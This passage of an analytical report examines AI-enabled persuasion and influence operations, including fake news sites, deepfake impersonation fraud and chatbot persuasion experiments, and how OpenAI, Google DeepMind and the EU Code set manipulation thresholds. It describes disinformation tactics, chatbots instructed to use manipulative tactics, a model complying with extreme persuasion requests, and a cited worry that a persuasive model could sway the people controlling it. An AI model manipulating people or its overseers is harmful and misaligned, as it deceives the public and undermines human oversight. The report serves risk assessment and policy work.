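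AI therefore helped the operators publish far more without a noticeable loss of persuasiveness. Quality seems to have stayed about the same, with the model matching the older, human-written propaganda, so the study can't support the inference sometimes drawn from it that quality doesn't matter. Readers might well have responded differently if the model had written gibberish.

Wack and colleagues think the ordinary articles, whose main purpose may not have been to persuade, served as a backdrop for more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. A site with fresh articles on crime, guns and foreign news looks more like a newspaper than a site with one story about yachts. The model's fluent writing thus improved the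 quality of each article and also helped frame the yacht story as news. The survey couldn't measure this framing effect because it tested only articles on Ukraine, not the effect of the whole site on a false story.

### Borrowing a real outlet

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated stories under their names. The operatives were trying to place the stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who also worked on the DC Weekly study, as saying that the material "looked and felt and read authentic", enough that legitimate outlets published it.

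This partly answers Simon and Altay. Readers may trust an article because of the outlet that carries it, but an editor has to accept it first, and clumsy copy is easier to reject. Quality can therefore matter much more to one editor than to the many people who read the result. The case doesn't show how many readers there were or what they came to believe.

Other campaigns impersonate real sources. A pro-Russian group that has experimented with AI mimics ABC and Politico, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Operation Overload, another pro-Russian campaign, emails its own fakes to hundreds of news and fact-checking organisations and asks them to investigate, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. An article that debunks a fake still shows it to the outlet's readers. The tactic makes sense only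 if the operators have too small an audience, and it suggests that they don't mind people learning the material is false.

### When the fake has to pass for someone

Fraud by impersonation is the strongest real-world evidence that realism matters. In February 2024, Hong Kong police described the best-known case, the video-meeting fraud mentioned in the last section. A finance worker at a multinational company received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The worker suspected a scam, but then joined a video meeting with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were fakes, which police believed the fraudsters had made from publicly available footage. Because they looked and sounded right, the worker put the doubts aside and made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$25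 million).

The worker received much the same request from much the same apparent source in the message and the video meeting, but only the meeting was convincing. This is close to a controlled comparison, but the format wasn't the only difference. The meeting also included more people, and a group of colleagues who all apparently accept a request is persuasive in itself. The worker had also had more time to get used to the idea. Still, crude faces and voices would probably have confirmed the worker's original suspicion.

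A fraudster's chance of success can be written as

chance of a response × chance that the target accepts the identity × chance that the target then pays

Realism mainly affects the second of the three chances. If they are 50%, 4% and 50%, the fraud works 1% of the time. If a better fake raises the second to 40%, the fraud works 10% of the time. The apparent source matters a great deal, since people rarely send millions to a stranger, but the fraudster can't benefit from it until the fake is good enough to pass. Beyond that point, extra realism adds little. Political videos are different because they can damage a reputation even among viewers who doubt them, as the experiments with fake scandals showed.

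Fraud also needs far fewer successes than election interference, since fooling one employee in a thousand can be very profitable, while changing one vote in a thousand rarely changes an election. But a single large theft can't show how often fraud succeeds because it is realistic. Failed attempts rarely make the news, and many fraudsters succeed with just an email.

The most famous political impersonation depended only partly on AI. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans street magician made the audio for a political consultant in 20 minutes, at a cost of $1. The consultant, who was later fined $6 million, also needed voters' phone numbers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Myths About How AI Will Affect 2024 Elections* (2024)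 gives this as an example of the planning that AI doesn't replace.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that it would work only on people who believed the president was calling to discourage them from voting. No one has established how many people believed this. An impersonator would have had much more trouble passing for a roomful of the finance worker's colleagues. Kapoor and Narayanan treat the four scams in WIRED's list as a separate problem, partly because more sophisticated videos could be more convincing in scams.

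### Getting people to listen

Unlike the finance worker, who had to attend the meeting, voters can choose not to talk to a chatbot about politics. The conversations that changed minds in paid experiments lasted roughly 9 to 15 minutes. Simon and Altay doubt that people would engage the same way without payment. They also cite research by Chen and others, which found that traditional campaign methods are currently much easier to scale than chatbot persuasion.

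Few people seek out such conversations. In an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 8% of US adults said they were using chatbots to get information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). In a May poll of registered voters, 15% planned to ask chatbots for political information (caucusai, 2026, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*). The two polls asked different groups different questions, so the lower October figure doesn't show that interest fell.

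People who ask chatbots about politics mostly want facts. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes political scientist Jonathan Nagler's analysis of conversations with Grok and ChatGPT. Between 5% and 18% of queries were political, and people asked factual questions, such as when the election was, much more often than they asked whom to vote for. Someone who wants to know the election date will usually end the conversation once the chatbot gives it.

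A rough calculation shows how much this limits the overall effect. Suppose all of Pew's 8% had met a chatbot as persuasive as the one in the debater study, and had stayed as long. Averaged over all adults, that chatbot's effects of 12.9 points straight after the conversation and 1.9 points months later would come to

0.08 × 12.9 ≈ 1.0 point at first, and 0.08 × 1.9 ≈ 0.15 points later

These are points on an attitude scale, not percentages of the vote. The true figure for 2026 must be much lower, since most chatbots weren't trying to persuade anyone. It could be higher in a future election if more people use chatbots for politics, or if a campaign reaches the right few thousand voters in a close race.

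It is harder to buy people's attention for a 15-minute conversation than for a 15-second song, but a company whose chatbot people already use every day doesn't have this problem. In mid-2025, Simon and Altay knew of no AI company that had said it would let political campaigns deliver tailored messages through its chatbot, and they expected legal challenges to any that tried. A company could still deliver such messages secretly, but the eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion suggests that a chatbot loses most of its persuasive power when it has to avoid suspicion.

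## How developers set thresholds for dangerous persuasion, and how the evidence bears on them

Many AI companies have promised to add safeguards once their models reach certain capability thresholds. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists nine developers with such thresholds in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A hacking threshold can refer to something the model does alone, such as breaking into a test network. Persuasion is harder to grade because the same message can succeed or fail depending on who receives it, who seems to have sent it and how often it appears.

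### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs which models it may release. The others were cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For persuasion, the company compared what a model could produce with what people already produce:

| Level | What the model's content would match | OpenAI's reasoning |
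|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | An op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a typical person | Like hiring a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Content that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

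OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

The scale graded quality, but the reasoning behind it was partly about quantity. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. A model could make any content up to its own level at almost no cost, so its level would show which kinds of persuasion were about to become abundant. OpenAI assumed that a flood of low-quality articles would make a negligible difference because the world already has so many. This assumption is the weakest part of the reasoning, because a thousand poor articles can make one claim familiar or an invented newspaper look real, even if each persuades hardly anyone.

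The gap between medium and high is also huge. Chatbots have clearly passed medium in conversation, since in the debater experiments they moved opinion nearly three times as far as randomly chosen survey workers did. They also beat elite debaters, but an elite debater is not a "country-wide change agent", which is the standard for high. OpenAI didn't define that phrase. If it means someone like the leader of a mass movement, much of that person's influence comes from followers, reputation and media access, which a stranger giving the same speech would lack. A test of a model's content alone therefore couldn't show that the model had reached this level.

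The critical level is easier to imagine testing, but the published experiments fall far short of it. In the debater experiments, 48% of people who had opposed the AI's position came to support it, which is a large share but far from almost everyone. The AI was also arguing about public policy, not asking people to harm themselves. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that all its levels were speculative.

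### Removal and partial return

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, a risk has to meet five criteria before the company sets thresholds for it:

1. There is a plausible route from the model's ability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the abilities that matter for that harm.
3. The harm is severe, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.
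4. The harm is new, in that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody can undo it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit the criteria but didn't say which ones persuasion failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its work on standards and laws for tracing the origin of content. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three replacements for the category: the company's rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

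The experiments partly support OpenAI. Most of a chatbot's effect on opinion fades within months, so the change is seldom irreversible, and shifts in opinion don't reliably predict behavior, so the relevant harm is hard to measure. But a very cheap persuader that beats elite debaters is plausibly new by OpenAI's own test, which includes cost and scale, and an election result stands even after voters' opinions have drifted back. OpenAI's conclusion depends mostly on the third criterion, which defines harm by deaths and economic damage. A stolen election might cause no deaths and no measurable economic damage, so this definition leaves out most of what people fear from political manipulation. OpenAI's conclusion follows fairly well from its definition, and the disagreement is mainly about whether the definition is a good one.

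Parts of the old category now appear in other categories. In 2023 it included tests for deception and for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. The 2025 version mentions social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under undermining safeguards, two "research categories" that OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for.

Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was much more critical. He agreed that society has to respond to AI persuasion but thought this did "not get OpenAI off the hook", and he quoted the old critical level. His objection is strongest at that level, because a model that could persuade almost anyone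 could also persuade the officials and engineers responsible for controlling it, and society might then respond too late. The objection is weaker for today's models, which shift opinions by about ten points.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also complained that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular purpose. Fortune doesn't connect this change to persuasion, but it matters there too. In the 2025 experiments, further training and selecting the most persuasive draft made a model small enough for a laptop about as persuasive as GPT-4o, which a test of the original small model would not have shown.

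OpenAI has since brought persuasion back in a limited way, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European law. Harmful manipulation is one of the framework's four risk categories and covers influence operations and election interference. The framework sets three tiers of ability for each of the other categories (cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks) but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company thinks that monitoring a model after release may deal with manipulation better than testing it beforehand. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework, which has no persuasion category, was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore recognises manipulation as a serious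 risk again but has set no level of persuasive ability that would stop a release.

### Google's manipulation level

Google moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's removal, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. The current wording is in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, from April. A model reaches the level if it meets two conditions:

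- As people interact with it, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings that Google has identified.
- This would reasonably lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

Before publicly releasing a model that reached the level, Google would have to make a documented case that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Google also recommends protecting such a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It doesn't recommend stronger protection, because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to have ways of defending itself. Like OpenAI, Google calls its approach exploratory.

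Version 3.1 also introduced earlier warning levels for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review from the research organisation GovAI, welcomes these levels because they let a company act before a risk becomes severe. Google created one such level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that can hide what they are doing, but none for manipulation. Version 3.1 was the latest version Google DeepMind listed in July 2026.

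Under the second condition, Google's level depends on more than how well a model argues, because a persuasive model can't cause severe harm without reaching people. The first condition makes the level narrower than it needs to be. Its wording seems to leave out operations like the DC Weekly website, because people who read a propaganda article never interact with the model that wrote it. OpenAI's 2023 scale covered both articles and conversations.

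Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the level to one model. Google recruited 610 people in Britain through an online survey platform. Of these, 189 read flashcards with common arguments about a topic, and 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative tactics it could use. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers recorded who was willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

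The measure of success was an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the ratio compares the odds in two groups. In the larger study that Google DeepMind published the following March, 49% of people who talked to a manipulative chatbot about policy crossed to its side, against 31% of those who read cards, so the odds ratio was

(0.49 / 0.51) / (0.31 / 0.69) ≈ 2.1

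A value of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards.

Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, outperformed the cards on most measures. The newer model used manipulative tactics more often but wasn't significantly more effective. Google concluded that the results were not close to its alert threshold, which is meant to give early warning that a model may soon reach the critical level. The text of the report gives no number for that threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much more persuasive a model would have to be to reach it. The researchers measured opinions immediately after one conversation and describe no follow-up, although longer-lasting changes in opinion are more dangerous.

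Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 14 pages on manipulation, up from fewer than four for Gemini 3 Pro, and includes testing by outside groups. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation. This suggests that Argon didn't reach the manipulation level, which would have required safeguards.

### The EU Code and other developers

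European rules now require companies to consider manipulation, even if they would not have chosen to. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the code into a template for company policies. It defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

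In METR's template, a developer always assesses manipulation, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The developer repeats the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed. For each risk, it defines tiers, including at least one that its models have not reached. OpenAI's framework does not meet that standard for manipulation, though METR warns that the template may not match the Code exactly.

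The definition fits the evidence better than a scale of content quality. It covers reach by mentioning large populations, and it includes deception, which can involve a false identity or a hidden purpose. Personalised targeting is its least well-supported part, since giving chatbots personal information about their listeners added less than half a point in the 2025 experiments. Under the template, developers also consider how many users a model has when they choose which further risks to assess.

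Anthropic has published a separate document to meet its European and Californian obligations, according to the GovAI review. If Anthropic follows the Code, it has to assess manipulation whether or not its own safety policy covers it. Meta bases its thresholds on how much a model would contribute to specific scenarios that could end in catastrophe. A company that applied this approach to persuasion would have to describe the whole campaign, including how the material reaches people, before setting a threshold.

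*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, includes persuasion and manipulation among seven risk areas and uses yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits. It counts any significant shift of opinion as manipulation. Nearly every recent chatbot would meet that criterion given a large enough sample, so meeting it is very little evidence that a model is dangerous.

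### Reach, effect and fading

Suppose one campaign holds 100,000 chatbot conversations that move opinion by 10 points on average. Another sends 1,000,000 people a written message that moves each reader by 7 points. These effects are close to those of GPT-4.5 in the 2025 experiments. The total change that survives a month is roughly

people reached × share who pay attention × effect × share of the effect retained

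The unit is the person-point, a one-point shift in one person's opinion. About 40% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained after a month. The figures for attention and how fast the messages' effects fade are guesses.

| Campaign | Pay attention | Retained | Person-points after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100% | 40% | 400,000 |
| Messages | 100% | 40% | 2,800,000 |
| Messages that fade quickly | 100% | 5% | 350,000 |
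| Messages that most people ignore | 10% | 40% | 280,000 |

A threshold based on the effect per person would always rank the conversations as more dangerous. Measured by total effect, the messages have seven times the impact of the conversations if everyone reads them and their effect lasts as long. They have less impact than the conversations if fewer than one person in seven reads them, or if less than about 6% of their effect survives. Readership and persistence are both unknown, and each matters more than the difference between 10 points and 7.

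The sum is also flawed, because it counts moving ten people by one point the same as moving one person by ten, and in an election neither may change a vote. But it shows how a test of quality could miss the danger from a weak model. DC Weekly more than doubled its output with a 2023 model that wrote no more persuasively than the site's old articles. Repetition can make a claim more believable whoever wrote it. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire cost $1 and relied more on a familiar voice than on a good argument.

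An evaluation can also overstate the danger. The chatbots that out-argued elite debaters would alarm evaluators, but only 8% of American adults told Pew they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, and most chatbots have no instructions to persuade anyone. A very persuasive model that only a few hundred programmers use poses little threat to an election. A false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger, but it could delay a useful model for little benefit.

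Even the quality score depends on how the evaluator runs the test. Limiting the AI's replies to human length and speed erased its lead over coached debaters. A company that capped its chatbot's replies during testing could therefore record a much smaller effect than a campaign would get without the cap. Measuring only opinions is also risky, because the prompts that changed opinions most in the petition experiments weren't the best at getting signatures. Google's tests avoid this problem by measuring both opinions and actions.

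### Why developers test the model anyway

Before release, a developer can measure how well a model persuades under fixed conditions and compare the result with the previous model's. The developer doesn't know which campaigns will use the model, what they will name their accounts or how many followers those accounts will have.

Many of the framing tactics are also old and cheap. Anyone can invent an expert or repeat a slogan, and the Knight Institute's review found that the deceptive election fakes of 2024 would have cost a few hundred dollars each to make without AI. If a threshold is meant to catch what AI adds, it makes sense to focus on what people couldn't already do.

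The strongest reason to think output quality matters is that larger and better-trained models tended to persuade more in the 2025 experiments. Because persuasiveness multiplies with reach, a model that is 20% more persuasive increases the total effect of every campaign that adopts it by 20%, and the absolute gain is largest in campaigns that already reach many people. Quality can also make the framing believable, as when an editor accepts fluent articles or a realistic face convinces a suspicious finance worker.

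These reasons justify continuing to test models, but not relying on the test results alone. Developers decide whether to offer voice cloning, how many messages a customer can generate and whether political groups may use the service, even though they don't choose the campaigns. Some tactics are also much harder to carry out at scale. One person can run a fake account, but running a thousand that hold believable conversations used to take a large staff.

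Monitoring, which OpenAI prefers, can work only when people use a model through the company's own servers, where investigators can look for suspicious activity. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the developer seeing how they use it. For those models, testing before release is the only chance to discover how persuasive they are.

### Measuring what a new model adds

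One improvement would be to compare each model with the tools that people already have. Google and OpenAI both do this in principle, but Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's 2025 criteria use the tools of about 2021. The choice of baseline matters because if evaluators compare each model only with its predecessor, five models in a row could each add 2 points without any looking alarming, even though together they would add 10.

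Small gains are also easy to miss. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for where people started. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two models, each would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 2² ≈ 880 people

Even if 421 people had talked to each model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro test would have missed a gain of this size about half the time. A larger test is affordable. Testing 1,760 people would cost about £9,000 at £5 each, an invented but realistic rate. Time is the bigger constraint, because the researchers have to recruit people, get ethical approval and ideally wait a month to see which effects last.

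A fixed starting point also becomes less informative with age. People in 2026 already have access to persuasive chatbots, so a comparison with 2021 can't show what one more release would change. A comparison with current rivals can. Google, for example, allows that a release may add little risk if other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. But every company could truthfully make that argument about the others while the total risk kept growing. Evaluators would do better to report both comparisons.

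### Varying the model and the messenger together

Developers could also test strong and weak models with different cues. In the simplest version, an older and a newer model each write posts for two imitation accounts, one belonging to a stranger and the other to a supposed local doctor. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Stranger | Supposed doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 4 points | 8 points |
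| Newer model | 7 points | 11 points |

Here the false identity adds 4 points and the newer model adds 3, so the older model posing as a doctor scores higher than the newer one with no false identity. A company that saw this result would have reason to worry about impersonation at every level of ability. If the bottom right figure were 16 instead, impersonation would be more effective with the better model, and a capability threshold would deserve more weight. Replacing the two models with strong and weak arguments would show whether people respond to the reasoning or only to the claimed identity.

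Detecting an interaction requires a large sample. With the same standard deviation as before, an 80% chance of finding a 3-point interaction would take about 780 people in each of the four groups, or about 3,100 in all. Adding a third factor, such as whether readers learn the campaign's purpose, would double both the number of groups and the number of people needed in each. The researchers would have to deceive participants about the doctor and tell them the truth afterwards, which rules out most tests on real social networks.

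### Distracted readers and repeated messages

Paid participants who have agreed to a conversation are more attentive than people on social media. A more realistic test would mix AI-written posts into a simulated feed of sport, gossip and family photographs, and let people scroll as they liked. Some would see a claim once, and others would see it ten times over several weeks. The researchers would ask about the claim only later, in a survey that seemed to have another purpose.

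The effects would probably be much smaller than in a conversation, so a study would need many more participants. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Participants also drop out of long studies, and if 30% leave, researchers have to start with about 1.4 times as many as they need. The eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion took 12 weeks in all, including time for participants to get used to the platform.

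Few developers would hold back a model for three months to test persuasion. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI called for more automated tests because it was releasing models more often, and a long study with human participants is neither automated nor fast. As a compromise, developers could run the long study on the current model and use the results to adjust short tests of the next one. If 10% of the effect measured in conversations with paid participants remained in a feed, evaluators could apply that ratio to the new model's score. The estimate would be too low if the new model were unusually good at something that only matters in a feed, such as writing headlines that stop people scrolling.

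### Willingness and safeguards

A persuasive model is of little use to a propagandist if it refuses to help. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never did. Gemini 3 Pro, which fell well short of Google's manipulation level, complied with almost any request without being jailbroken.

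The two findings are compatible, since one concerns what the model will attempt and the other how well it succeeds. But the model's willingness may matter more to someone choosing a tool. According to Google, independent testers using their own methods sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of openly harmful replies. That result is harder to reconcile with Kowal and colleagues' finding. The two probably differ because of what the testers asked for and what they counted as harmful.

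Safeguards can also make a model less persuasive when it does not refuse. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes how models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but telling them to use only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote the theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Later corrections also reversed the increase in belief. An accuracy rule should help much less in ordinary politics, where a campaign can usually find many true claims for either side of an issue such as a transport tax.

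Tests of willingness are cheap because they can run without human participants. Their main drawback is that their results go out of date, because a customer can write new instructions and someone with the weights can train the refusals away.

### Triggers based on deployment

Developers could address the problem of reach most directly by tying safeguards to how people use a model as well as to its ability. For example, a developer could require a review, even for a weak model, before adding voice cloning, letting a chatbot start conversations on its own, or allowing a customer to send political messages to more than 100,000 people.

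Google's framework considers the scale of a release mainly when judging the risk that remains after a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. A small or private release can therefore make a strong model more acceptable, but a very large release doesn't bring a weak model under the manipulation rules. In principle, Google could easily cover such models by estimating the effect per person from its tests, multiplying it by the expected audience, and reviewing any product whose total passed a fixed threshold.

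Measuring the audience is difficult. A developer can count the articles it generates for a customer but not the people who read them on another company's website, so it would need data from social networks or publishers. It would also have to look at what customers write, which threatens their privacy and would let a private company decide which political messages deserve investigation, including those of legitimate campaigns that use AI to translate leaflets. Monitoring often catches a campaign only after it has begun. The Iranian operatives OpenAI caught had already produced almost 100 stories.

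Limits on volume are also easy to avoid. A campaign can stay below them by opening many accounts or dividing its work among several companies. To detect a campaign divided this way, the companies would have to share information about suspicious customers, and the limits still wouldn't apply to anyone who runs an open model on their own computers.
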